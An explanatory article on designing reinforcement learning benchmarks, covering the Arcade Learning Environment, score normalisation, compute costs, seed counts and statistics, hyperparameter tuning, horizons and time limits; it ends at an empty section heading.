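# Designing reinforcement learning benchmarks: trading off accessibility, task coverage and realism

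## What a reinforcement learning benchmark is and what it is for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers in future. A reinforcement learning benchmark is a set of simulated tasks, with rules for training and scoring, on which researchers compare learning algorithms or measure finished programs. Researchers rely on benchmarks because they have little theory to guide them, so they mostly have to run a new algorithm and an old one to find out whether the new one is better. Plaat (2020) wrote in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, that experiment and engineering drove many of the field's best-known advances, and that a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks,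 was still future work.

### The learning loop

The program that chooses what to do is the agent, and the program it acts in is the environment. One example of an environment is Breakout, a 1978 game for the Atari 2600 home console. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of coloured bricks.

At each step the environment passes the agent an observation. In Breakout this is the screen, a grid of 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each. The agent then chooses an action. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* documentation page lists four: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), move right and move left. The environment then advances the game and returns a new screen and a reward, which is the number of points just scored. The reward is zero on most steps and positive when the ball destroys a brick, with the amount depending on the brick's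 colour.

An episode is one complete game, from the reset until the player has lost all five lives. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, which in Breakout is the final score. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing among the four actions. It assigns each action a probability based on what the agent has observed. Learning means changing the policy so that the average return rises.

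*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the loop as a Markov decision process. At step *t*, the environment is in a state *s* and the agent takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state *s′* with probability *p(s′ | s, a)* and issues a reward that depends on *s*, *a* and *s′*. "Markov" means that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A single Breakout screen doesn't, because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so most agents receive the last four images together.

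The return of an episode with *T* steps is the sum of its rewards, *R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T*. Most algorithms train on a discounted version, *R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …*, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward received 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of its value; with γ = 0.9999, it counts for about 0.99. Benchmark tables nearly always report the undiscounted sum, so agents are usually scored on a different objective from the one they were trained on. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, accepts this as a possible form of test but asks researchers to state the discount factors for both training and evaluation.

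The horizon is the number of steps over which an agent's actions are judged, usually the length of an episode. Benchmark designers have to set it because some episodes would otherwise never end. In Breakout, for example, the game waits for the player to serve, so an agent that does nothing earns no reward and stays in the same episode indefinitely. Most published Atari results use a cap of 108,000 frames, which is half an hour of play at the console's 60 frames per second.

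The training budget is the number of environment steps an algorithm may use to learn before it is scored. The usual Atari budget is 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play. Agents typically repeat each action for four frames, so this is 50 million decisions. Another popular budget is only 100,000 decisions, a little under two hours of play. Papers report budgets sometimes in frames and sometimes in decisions, so confusing the two gives an error of a factor of four. Early Atari work fixed the number of episodes instead. Machado and colleagues object that this gives more data to algorithms that learn early, which exaggerates their lead. In Breakout, for example, a good player keeps the ball in play and so has longer episodes.

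### The Arcade Learning Environment

Researchers use Breakout through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012; journal version 2013). The ALE wraps an emulator, a program that imitates the old console and runs the original games. It sends the agent's joystick movements to the emulator and turns each change in the game score into a reward.

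Bellemare and colleagues used 55 games, five for tuning their algorithms and 50 for testing. Later authors refer to about 60, and most full evaluations now use a standard list of 57. The software now includes many more games. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists 210 registered environments, with two versions of each game, and its *ALE Release Notes* record a new software release on 29 May 2026.

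The games' origin explains much of the ALE's appeal. Professional designers wrote them for people to enjoy, years before anyone thought of training agents on them, so no researcher could design a task to suit a favoured algorithm. People can also learn to play them, which shows that a solution exists. Timing also helped, because Plaat recalls that game researchers widely regarded neural networks as too slow and inaccurate until 2013, when a simple network learned Atari games from the pixels alone. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, counted 2,295 citations of the ALE by March 2022, against 610 for the next most cited benchmark of its kind.

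Raw scores from different games do not share a scale. The reference human scores 30.5 in Breakout and 69,571 in a detective game, Private Eye. Researchers therefore convert each raw score into a normalised score, on which random play is 0 and the reference human is 100:

normalised score = 100 × (score − random) / (human − random)

Agent57, a system built at DeepMind (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, *Agent57*, 2020), averaged 790.4 points in Breakout, where random play earns 1.7 and the human scored 30.5. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human is 100, Agent57 scores 100 × (790.4 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 2,739, which means it finished about 27 times as far above random play as the human did.

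Normalised scores are still not fully comparable across games. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides' points. Random play loses by 20.7 on average and the reference human wins by 14.6, so a perfect agent, which wins by 21, gets a normalised score of only 118. An average over games would mostly reflect games like Breakout, where scores can far exceed the human's. This is partly why the headline figure is usually the median over the 57 games.

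The "human" in the formula is a weaker standard than the word suggests. Castro explains that it refers to the test gamer Mnih and colleagues employed for their 2015 work on the Deep Q-Network (DQN), the first algorithm to reach human level in a large share of the games. Aitchison and colleagues print a table of average human scores and warn that these differ from the professional scores in the 2015 work. Yet *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) attributes the numbers in that table to Mnih and colleagues' professional player. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues concede that the reference may underestimate what people can do. A score of 100 is useful because everyone divides by the same constants, but it is weak evidence about the limits of human play.

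### Comparing algorithms and measuring agents

Researchers use benchmarks both to compare learning algorithms and to measure finished agents, and the two uses are easy to confuse. To compare algorithms, they train each one from scratch on every task with the same training budget and see which learned more. To measure an agent, they freeze its policy, run it for some episodes and average the returns. This measurement does not depend on how the policy acquired its skill, so the policy may have been trained for years, been trained to imitate human players or, if it is a language model, never been trained on the game at all.

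Bellemare and colleagues' original protocol can be used both to measure an agent and to compare algorithms. Each algorithm trained for 5,000 episodes on each game and then played 500 more without learning. The last 500 episodes measure the trained agent's performance, and repeating the whole procedure for every algorithm allows the algorithms to be compared.

Despite its name, Agent57 is a separate agent for each of 57 games. Its developers trained each one from scratch, using the same algorithm and settings, so the network that plays Breakout well has had no practice at Pong. The algorithm is general in the sense that nobody had to adjust it from game to game.

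Confusing how well a trained agent plays with how efficiently its algorithm learns does most harm when agents train on different numbers of frames. Agent57 has a median normalised score of 1,975, and Rainbow, an earlier DeepMind algorithm, has 227. These scores are fair evidence that Agent57's trained policies play far better. They do not show that Agent57 learns more from the same experience, because it used about 90 billion frames, 450 times the usual number. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting scores at several points during training, so that readers can see the speed of learning as well as the final result.

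Algorithms are easier to compare in image classification than in reinforcement learning. Classifiers are usually scored on a test set, a fixed set of labelled pictures that is not used for training. Every classifier sees the same pictures, whatever answers it gives. Scoring a new classifier takes one pass through the set, and its accuracy can be compared directly with one measured on the same set five years ago.

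A reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data, so two algorithms playing the same game learn from different experience. In Breakout, an agent that misses every ball loses its five lives within seconds and sees little except an intact wall, while one that digs a tunnel through the bricks sees the ball bouncing above them. Giving both algorithms the same recorded dataset would change the problem to offline reinforcement learning, in which algorithms cannot try out actions. To compare a new algorithm with an old one, researchers therefore have to run training again.

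Training only the new algorithm and copying the old one's score from its paper is risky. Aitchison and colleagues compared Rainbow's median score of 147 in one set of experiments with the 223 in their collection of published results, and suspected that different environment settings caused the gap. Such differences are easy to introduce by accident. Of four popular software libraries that Castro lists, two end a training episode by default when the agent loses a life and two continue it. He shows that this choice can change an algorithm's results considerably.

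Unlike image classifiers, which are tested on pictures they have not seen, Atari agents are normally tested on the same game they trained on. The original games contain no randomness, so an agent could in principle score highly by replaying a memorised sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues addressed this with "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one (with 25% probability at each step in the current default). This stops blind replay from working, but it does not test whether the agent could handle a changed game, such as one with a wall of a different shape.

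### What makes a benchmark hard to design

Benchmarks take a lot of computing time because agents must be trained again for every comparison. Aitchison and colleagues estimate that a single run of Rainbow on all 57 games takes 13,680 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Tasks also differ in horizon, the number of steps an attempt lasts. Bellemare and colleagues contrast games of Pong that last 10,000 steps with the 200 to 1,000 steps usual in other test domains, so a training budget that allows thousands of attempts at one task may allow only a few hundred at another. Rewards can be so sparse that an agent acting at random seldom receives one. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before its first point. Benchmarks also saturate quickly, meaning that the best agents score too high for the tasks to separate them. Agent57 passed the human reference in all 57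 Atari games only seven years after the ALE's journal publication.

A designer who works within these limits has three aims: accessibility, coverage and realism. Accessibility is how little money, hardware and time a researcher needs to run the benchmark properly. Anyone can download the ALE for free, but few academic groups can afford to run the full 57-game evaluation with enough repeated runs (seeds) to trust the result. Coverage is how wide a range of abilities and situations the tasks call on. Breakout alone exercises timing and aim. The full suite adds mazes, shooting, sport and exploration, but each added game requires another training run. Realism is how closely the tasks share the features of the real problem they stand for, so it is undefined until the designer names that problem. Castro points out that most researchers in the field do not care about Atari as such and hope that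 their methods will carry over to practical uses. A game is an easier setting than those uses because it gives an exact running score and can be restarted freely.

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Craftax* that benchmarks for open-ended learning, in which an agent must keep finding new things to do in a large, varied world, tended to offer either coverage or accessibility, but not both. In their view, Crafter, NetHack and Minecraft had rich enough worlds but ran too slowly for anyone without enormous computing resources. Minigrid, a family of small grid worlds, and Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, were fast but too simple to be much of a challenge.

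A small training budget can also change what a benchmark tests. Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional Minecraft that its author meant as a test of exploration and long-term reasoning. Its rules allow 1 million training steps, while the NetHack benchmark suggests 1 billion. Matthews and colleagues observe that in practice Crafter became mostly a test of sample efficiency, or how much an algorithm can learn from little experience.

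Their complaint deserves some skepticism because they were introducing their own benchmark. Whether a game is "too simple" also depends on its purpose. Procgen's designers wanted to know whether skill carries over to unseen levels, and a simple game is enough to test that. A rich world can also run fast. When Matthews and colleagues rewrote Crafter to run on a graphics processor, it ran up to 250 times faster with nearly the same rules, so much of the slowness had come from the code rather than the game.

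## Working out what a fair comparison will cost

A designer can estimate what a benchmark will cost its users before building it. The estimate matters because researchers who cannot afford to run a benchmark properly tend to run it with too few tasks or too few seeds. For a comparison of learning algorithms, the formula is:

GPU-hours = algorithms × tasks × seeds × hyperparameter settings × training budget ÷ training speed

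A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the neural network. Dividing the training budget by the training speed gives the time one run takes, and multiplying the other four factors gives the number of runs.

Training speed is the number of environment steps the whole system completes per hour, including the time it spends updating the network. It is lower than throughput, which counts only simulation. The gap is large in Atari, where Aitchison and colleagues note that faster emulators bring only minor savings because training the policy takes much more compute than running the game.

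### One full run of Atari

In 2022, Aitchison and colleagues estimated the cost of reproducing two well-known results. For Rainbow, they assumed ten days on one GPU for each game, or 13,680 GPU-hours in total. That would have cost $35,759 at Google's cloud prices, or $10,670 on preemptible machines, which are cheaper because the provider can take them back at any time.

Agent57 collected its 90 billion frames per game from 256 copies of the game, each running at about 260 frames per second. That takes 375 hours per game and 21,375 GPU-hours for the suite, which cost $110,352, or $30,673 on preemptible machines. Its GPU-hours were only 1.6 times Rainbow's, despite the far larger number of frames. The dollar cost rose by more because Aitchison and colleagues assumed that running the games would require a machine with 64 processor cores, which cost nearly as much per hour as the GPU and aren't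 counted in GPU-hours.

These figures are out of date, since they rest on guesses about the hardware of the time and newer GPUs are faster. They are also lower bounds, because they cover one seed and exclude tuning and testing. The Rainbow figure is uncertain by a factor of two, because Aitchison and colleagues also mention an estimate of five days per game.

For example, eight GPUs running for four weeks provide 5,376 GPU-hours. At ten days per game, this is enough to run one seed of Rainbow on 22 of the 57 games. Even at five days per game, one seed on the full suite would take 6,840 GPU-hours. Comparing two such algorithms on the full suite with five seeds each, at ten days per game, would take 136,800 GPU-hours, or almost two years on the same eight GPUs.

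Researchers can cut the "algorithms" factor by reusing other people's runs of the older algorithm. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) provides nearly 25,000 recorded runs, totalling 72,000 hours, with the code, settings and software versions needed to repeat each one. One case study in the paper changed a single component of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The researchers trained only the changed version, with three runs in each of 15 environments, and used existing runs as the baseline. If the new runs start from the same code and command as the existing ones, this avoids comparing against a score copied from a paper with different environment settings.

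### Why one seed is not enough

Benchmarks are used to compare algorithms, but a single run produces only one agent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to one laboratory rat and an algorithm to a subspecies. One rat's performance in a maze is not enough to judge its subspecies. Agents trained with the same algorithm start with different random network weights and then see different data. One may find a reward early and another much later, which affects everything they learn afterwards. Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents with identical settings in one small maze, and the best and worst learned at very different rates.

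Reusing the same random seeds does not solve the problem. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained one algorithm 100 times, repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds, and found little correlation between the two sets of scores. GPU calculations are not always exactly repeatable, and even where they are, readers want to know whether the result would hold with other seeds.

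The number of seeds needed depends on how much scores vary between seeds and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. For two algorithms with separate runs, the standard formula is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here *n* is the number of seeds per algorithm, σ is the standard deviation of the score between seeds, and Δ is the true difference between the algorithms. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of declaring a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Halving Δ quadruples the number of seeds needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, gives examples with a measured σ of 0.05. Detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

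Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured the variation between seeds on one small gridworld task, in which an agent must find a red ball. He trained both algorithms on the same seeds so that he could compare them seed by seed. Detecting a true gap of 20 points in success rate took 3 seeds, a gap of 10 points took 11, and a gap of 5 points took 43.

The number of seeds needed also depends on the choice of score. Some studies report only whether each run "acquired" the task, that is, passed a threshold. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved agents with new random numbers, this result changed for 8 of 30 runs. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 93 seeds.

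*CRAX* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows diminishing returns from extra seeds. Its developers ran 20 seeds on each of eight environments. The average width of the confidence interval across tasks fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and further seeds narrowed it little on most tasks. With three seeds, they could not tell which method was best. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores and the next 17 differed from them. A few runs can therefore give a wrong score with a misleadingly narrow interval.

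### Jordan and colleagues' test of benchmark statistics

In *Position*, the most thorough study of this problem, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous benchmarking usually takes too much computation to be practical. They tested eight standard algorithms, including PPO and several versions of older methods, on 14 small environments: classic control problems such as balancing a pole, three pinball tasks, and simple chains and grids.

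They ran each of the 112 pairs of algorithm and environment about 334,000 times, about 37 million runs in all, which gave them a close approximation to each algorithm's true distribution of scores. They then simulated ordinary benchmark studies by drawing 10, 25, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 seeds per pair from the recorded runs. They repeated this 1,000 times for each number of seeds, each time computing 95% confidence intervals for the algorithms' overall scores, so they could count how often the intervals missed the true scores.

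They also compared two ways of combining environments. Uniform weighting counts every environment equally. Adversarial weighting sets the weights by solving a two-player game, so that no algorithm can come first merely because the weights suit it.

With 100 seeds, the average interval was about 0.150 wide under uniform weighting and 0.183 under adversarial weighting, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Many published gains are smaller than that. With few seeds, the 95% intervals also missed the true scores too often. Under uniform weighting, the failure rate fell to the intended 5% only above 100 seeds according to Jordan and colleagues' text, but at 50 according to the caption of the corresponding plot. For adversarial weighting of both the environments and the reference algorithms used to scale scores, the caption gives 10 seeds, but those intervals were so wide that they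 seldom separated the algorithms. A third variant, with adversarial weights on the environments alone, needed 100. Jordan and colleagues generally advise against trusting such intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per pair.

They next measured how many algorithms' intervals overlapped the leader's. Three algorithms with well-separated scores were easy to rank, while three with similar scores needed many more seeds. Adding environments reduced the uncertainty. Because no algorithm was best everywhere, identifying the top one could take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

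At Rainbow's speed, 100 seeds for two algorithms on 57 games would cost 2.7 million GPU-hours, about 500 times the example budget.

A typical study probably needs fewer seeds than this. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at the same time, which is stricter than what is needed to compare one new method with one baseline. They also treated algorithms with overlapping intervals as tied. Agarwal and colleagues point out that two intervals can overlap even when an interval for the difference between the scores excludes zero, so researchers should compute the interval for the difference. Even so, three seeds are too few to support a claimed gain of 2%.

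### The interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend an approach that takes less compute, for researchers who can do only 3 to 10 runs per task. It uses a different summary score and reports an interval around it.

The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0, 5, 20, 40, 60, 90, 150 and 3,000. The mean is 421, almost entirely because of one run. The median is 50, but it depends only on the two middle scores. The IQM averages 20, 40, 60 and 90 to get 52.5. The IQM varies less than the median from one set of seeds to another because it uses half of the data.

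The interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each task, with any run allowed to appear more than once, and calculates the interquartile mean (IQM) of all the resampled scores. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling each task separately keeps the mix of tasks fixed, and pooling 26 games with ten runs each gives 260 scores rather than ten.

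Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with a training budget of 100,000 decisions. They ran each algorithm 100 times per game and drew smaller samples from those runs. With ten runs, the 95% intervals were about as reliable as they should be, but with three they were too narrow. Median scores needed 50 to 100 runs for a small uncertainty, and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. The median was also biased, by an amount that depended on the number of runs. For the SPR algorithm, the expected median changed by about 5 points on the normalised scale between 3 and 100 runs, while the interquartile mean (IQM) changed by 0.6.

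The IQM gives a reliable summary with fewer runs, but it only partly addresses Jordan and colleagues' objection. They chose the mean partly because they wanted a score that reflects failures, and the IQM discards the worst quarter of the runs. If an algorithm did badly on 14 of the 57 Atari games, its IQM would be the same whether it scored slightly below its usual level on those games or scored nothing. Agarwal and colleagues also propose an "optimality gap", the average amount by which runs fall short of the human score, which counts these failures. A designer who cares about reliability should require both the IQM and the optimality gap.

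The IQM also does not make it easy to tell two close algorithms apart. When Agarwal and colleagues applied their methods to published results on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten. On Procgen, several claimed improvements had only a 50 to 70% probability of being better on a randomly chosen task. The existing runs were not enough to settle the ranking, and the intervals correctly reflected this. Claims about single games are even harder to support and need at least 20 to 30 runs per game.

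Finding out that ten runs are enough also took a lot of compute. The study used 18,200 runs of three to five hours each, or 2,400 to 3,600 GPU-days. That is 11 to 16 times the example budget, even though the study used one of the versions of Atari that need the least compute.

### How tuning multiplies the bill

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 16 hyperparameters for DQN and 25 for Rainbow in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. Trying three values for each of just four hyperparameters gives 81 combinations. Running Rainbow on 57 games with one seed per combination would take 1.1 million GPU-hours.

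In practice researchers search with fewer seeds than they use for the final comparison. Patterson and colleagues recommend two stages. The researcher first tunes each algorithm, widening the search if the best value lies at the edge of the range, and then trains the chosen settings again with fresh seeds. Reusing the tuning runs as the final result would favour settings that were merely lucky. For each algorithm and task, the number of runs is then:

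runs = (settings × tuning seeds) + final seeds

A comparison is unfair if one algorithm gets more tuning than the other. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) describes an example. When Kaiser and colleagues introduced Atari 100k in 2019, their algorithm, SimPLe, beat Rainbow. But Rainbow's settings came from training runs of 200 million frames. Van Hasselt and colleagues retuned Rainbow for the short budget, called the result Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), and it beat SimPLe. DER used the same learning algorithm as Rainbow, so SimPLe had won mostly because Rainbow's original settings didn't suit the budget.

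Adkins and colleagues propose a way to measure how much an algorithm depends on tuning. Its hyperparameter sensitivity is its average score when each environment gets its own best setting, minus its average score under the best single setting for all environments. Suppose setting A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in another, while setting B scores 0.6 and 0.8. Choosing the best setting for each environment gives an average of 0.85. The best single setting, B, gives 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.15.

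One study measured the hyperparameter sensitivity of versions of PPO that rescale its inputs or learning signals, which many researchers believe makes the algorithm easier to tune. The experiment took 4.3 million runs and 13 trillion environment steps, which was feasible only because the robot simulations ran very fast. The versions that raised PPO's tuned score also raised its sensitivity. Some published improvements may therefore come from giving researchers more to tune.

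A benchmark can limit this effect by requiring one hyperparameter setting for all tasks. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests this rule with 250 runs of every combination of algorithm, setting and environment. When the usual search was repeated separately for each environment, the chosen learning rates varied widely. They varied much less under the single-setting rule, which therefore gives more repeatable results. The rule also lowers scores. Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran 108,000 experiments with two algorithms on 26 Atari games and concluded that no single setting will perform strongly everywhere. In some pairs of games, such as Kangaroo and Gopher, the best batch sizes for one were the worst for the other. Their finding also casts doubt on the common practice of tuning on three to five games and then testing on the full suite.

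Tuning only the learning rate saves money and seems reasonable on Atari. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the learning rate was the most influential hyperparameter for every algorithm across 54 Atari games. In 57 continuous-control environments, such as simulated robots, the most influential hyperparameter varied, so tuning only the learning rate could miss the main source of variation. A designer should publish the settings to search and the number of trials allowed, because otherwise each laboratory will choose for itself.

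### The training budget as a cost lever

Shortening each run is the easiest way to save money. Atari 100k gives an agent 400,000 frames instead of 200 million, which is 500 times fewer. GPU time falls by a factor of only about 60, from 240 hours per run to around four, partly because algorithms designed for short runs update the network more often. DER, for example, makes an update at every step, while Rainbow makes one every four steps.

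The table estimates the compute time for several designs. It uses 240 hours for a run of 200 million frames. For shorter runs, it uses Obando-Ceron and colleagues' times on an older GPU, which are about 36 hours for 40 million frames and up to 4 hours for Atari 100k.

| Design | GPU-hours | Share of example budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 algorithm, 57 games, 1 seed, 200 million frames | 13,680 | 2.5 times |
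| 2 algorithms, 57 games, 5 seeds, 200 million frames | 136,800 | 25 times |
| 2 algorithms, 26 games, 5 seeds, 40 million frames | 9,360 | 1.7 times |
| 2 algorithms, 26 games, 10 seeds, Atari 100k | 2,080 | 39% |
| 2 algorithms, 26 games, 100 seeds, Atari 100k | 20,800 | 3.9 times |

Only the Atari 100k design with ten seeds fits within the laboratory's 5,376 GPU-hours, and it leaves 3,296 for tuning. Testing one setting of both algorithms with three seeds takes 624 GPU-hours, so the laboratory can try five settings, for a total of 5,200 GPU-hours including the final runs. Five settings are few for an algorithm with 25 hyperparameters. Using fewer games, as Atari-5 does, would free GPU-hours for more tuning or seeds.

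A comparison run with a different training budget can produce a different winner. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the best hyperparameters at 100,000 decisions were mostly no longer the best at 40 million frames, even for the same algorithm on the same games. One of the most affected was a small constant in the optimizer, used mainly to prevent numerical errors. The best settings did mostly carry over between the two algorithms they studied, but those algorithms are closely related.

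Castro lists published experiments with 4 million, 40 million and 100 million frames, in addition to the two standard lengths, and suspects that computing cost drove most of these choices. He argues that the length should follow from the research question. Atari 100k is a sensible test of which algorithm learns most from two hours of play, but it is poor evidence about which will be best after 38 days. Another problem is that some agents now exceed the human reference even on Atari 100k. One check that takes little extra computation is to run the algorithms past the official budget. Castro gives the example of BBF, an algorithm whose developers trained it beyond 100,000 decisions to make sure that it kept improving.

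### Small controlled experiments

Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should rely less on benchmarks and do more scientific testing, their term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In their survey of 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% compared algorithms on benchmarks and 35% included scientific testing.

Their own example is about exploration, which is how an agent finds rewards it has not yet seen. They built a small grid of four rooms, with a reward of 5 at ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 at seventeen steps. Some agents received a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, and others began episodes in rarely visited places. They ran each method 100 times and measured each agent's return from the start, as well as how close it came to the best possible behaviour from every position in the grid. Agents that began in rarely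 visited places learned to act well across more of the grid. None of the methods came close to the optimum everywhere, and ranking them by return would not have shown this.

Reveron-Fonseca's study of the red ball task shows how such an experiment can overturn the obvious interpretation of a benchmark result. Over 30 seeds, an agent with a memory succeeded 84% of the time and an agent without one 59%. A memory lets an agent count steps, which helps because episodes end after 32 steps and the reward shrinks with time. The difference may therefore not come only from remembering what the agent has seen, which is the obvious explanation because the task hides most of the grid.

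He therefore trained further agents and tested them on new maps. The agent with memory succeeded 95.0% of the time. A network of the same size without memory reached 65.1%, or 91.7% when it also received the step number as an input. Erasing the first agent's memory at every step cut its success to 67.0%, and adding the step number brought it back to 91.5%. Most of the supposed benefit of memory therefore came from keeping track of the step number. The study took 188 runs and about 30 hours on a laptop without a GPU.

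The experiment does not show that memory serves mostly as a clock in other tasks, and Reveron-Fonseca limits his claim to one task, one learning algorithm and small networks. Jordan and colleagues still see a role for benchmarks, as checks that an idea works on larger and less controlled problems. A controlled experiment also does not show which of two finished agents performs better. It still needs enough seeds, although each one takes little compute in a small environment. When a researcher has enough compute for only one long run, Jordan and colleagues suggest saving the agent partway through training and briefly trying each variant from that saved copy. This shows how a change affects learning at that stage, but not whether it would lead to a better agent by the end of training.

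## Setting the episode length, the reward and the difficulty

A task's horizon and reward largely determine how big the training budget in the cost formula has to be. An untrained agent acts roughly at random, and it cannot learn from a reward it has never received. The designer therefore needs to know how long an agent acting at random takes to earn its first reward.

### A corridor with one rewarded sequence

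Picture a corridor that takes *H* steps to walk. At each step the agent chooses left or right. At the end it receives a reward of 1 if every choice matched one fixed sequence, and 0 otherwise. It gets no other hint. Each random choice is right half the time, so a random episode succeeds with probability 1/2^H, and the first success takes 2^H episodes on average. Each episode lasts *H* steps, so:

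expected steps = H × 2^H

| Horizon | Episodes | Steps | Time at 1,000 steps a second | Time at 1 million steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 10 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 21 million | 5.8 hours | 21 seconds |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 32 billion | 1 year | 8.9 hours |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 44 trillion | 1,400 years | 1.4 years |

Making the simulator a thousand times faster pays for only about ten more steps of horizon, because 2^10 is about 1,000.

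A better algorithm hardly helps either. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove that every algorithm has a worst case in which it must try about half of all possible action sequences to have a 50% chance of finding the best one. For the 20-step corridor, that takes about 10.5 million steps, compared with 14.5 million for random play, which sometimes repeats a sequence.

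Small changes to the task have a much bigger effect. Suppose a wrong choice drops the agent into a visible pit, where it stays until the episode ends. The task then has only 21 states, the 20 corridor positions and the pit. R-MAX, an algorithm that deliberately tries actions it has not tried before, needs at most states × actions × horizon steps, or 21 × 2 × 20 = 840. Random play still needs 21 million steps, so this version clearly separates deliberate exploration from random play. If the episode instead ends at the first mistake, the average random episode lasts about two steps, and random play needs only about 2.1 million.

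The designer can also give partial credit, with 1 point for each correct choice before the first mistake. The agent then learns the first choice in a few episodes, then the second, and so on. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the task stays easy for random exploration even if the environment gives all these points at the end of the episode. A delayed reward is therefore different from a sparse one. Random exploration fails in the original corridor because a nearly correct attempt scores the same as one that goes wrong at the first choice.

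### Time limits

The time limit can change which strategy is best. In the shooting game Demon Attack, an agent should take risks to score quickly if time is short, but concentrate on staying alive if it has plenty. Aitchison and colleagues use this example to explain why scores for the exploration algorithm Go-Explore are hard to compare with other scores. Its developers allowed 400,000 frames per game, almost two hours, instead of the usual 108,000.

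*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports similar problems with shorter limits. Some researchers stopped games after 5 minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. A limit can also hide differences between algorithms. Three successors of DQN had almost identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them survived until time ran out.

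Toromanoff et al. (2019) recommend setting no practical limit on episode length (they used 100 hours) and ending an episode early only after five minutes without a reward. The five-minute rule is needed partly because of bugs such as one in BattleZone, where the emulator sometimes got stuck in a state in which more than 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game. However, a single 100-hour episode contains 21.6 million frames, more than a tenth of the standard Atari training budget.

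Time limits also affect how agents learn. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tasks that really end at a fixed time from tasks where the limit is only a convenience for training.

Pardo and colleagues' simplest example of a task with a real deadline has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. It can never leave B, and it loses 1 point for every further step there. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn this plan, and the best it can do is never jump. Pardo and colleagues therefore add the remaining time to the observation. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward, an agent with this information learned to dive forward just before time ran out. Without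 the time in the observation, an agent may use its memory to count steps, as in Reveron-Fonseca's red ball task.

The dive is a good strategy if the goal is to cover the most distance in a fixed time, but not if the robot should keep hopping indefinitely. In that case, the time limit is only there to give the robot more varied experience by restarting it often, and the learning algorithm should not treat a timeout as the end of the task. Most algorithms estimate a state's value by adding the next reward to the estimated value of the next state. If the robot falls and the task ends, the next state is worth zero. If time runs out, the algorithm should instead use its estimate for the state the robot had reached. With this correction, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

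The environment therefore has to send separate signals for a real ending, usually called termination, and a timeout, called truncation. Current software supports this. *rl-triton* (2026) describes a library of GPU routines for these value calculations. The library uses a value of zero after a termination. After a truncation, it uses a separately supplied value, because the next entry in the recorded data belongs to a new episode.

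### Discounting and late rewards

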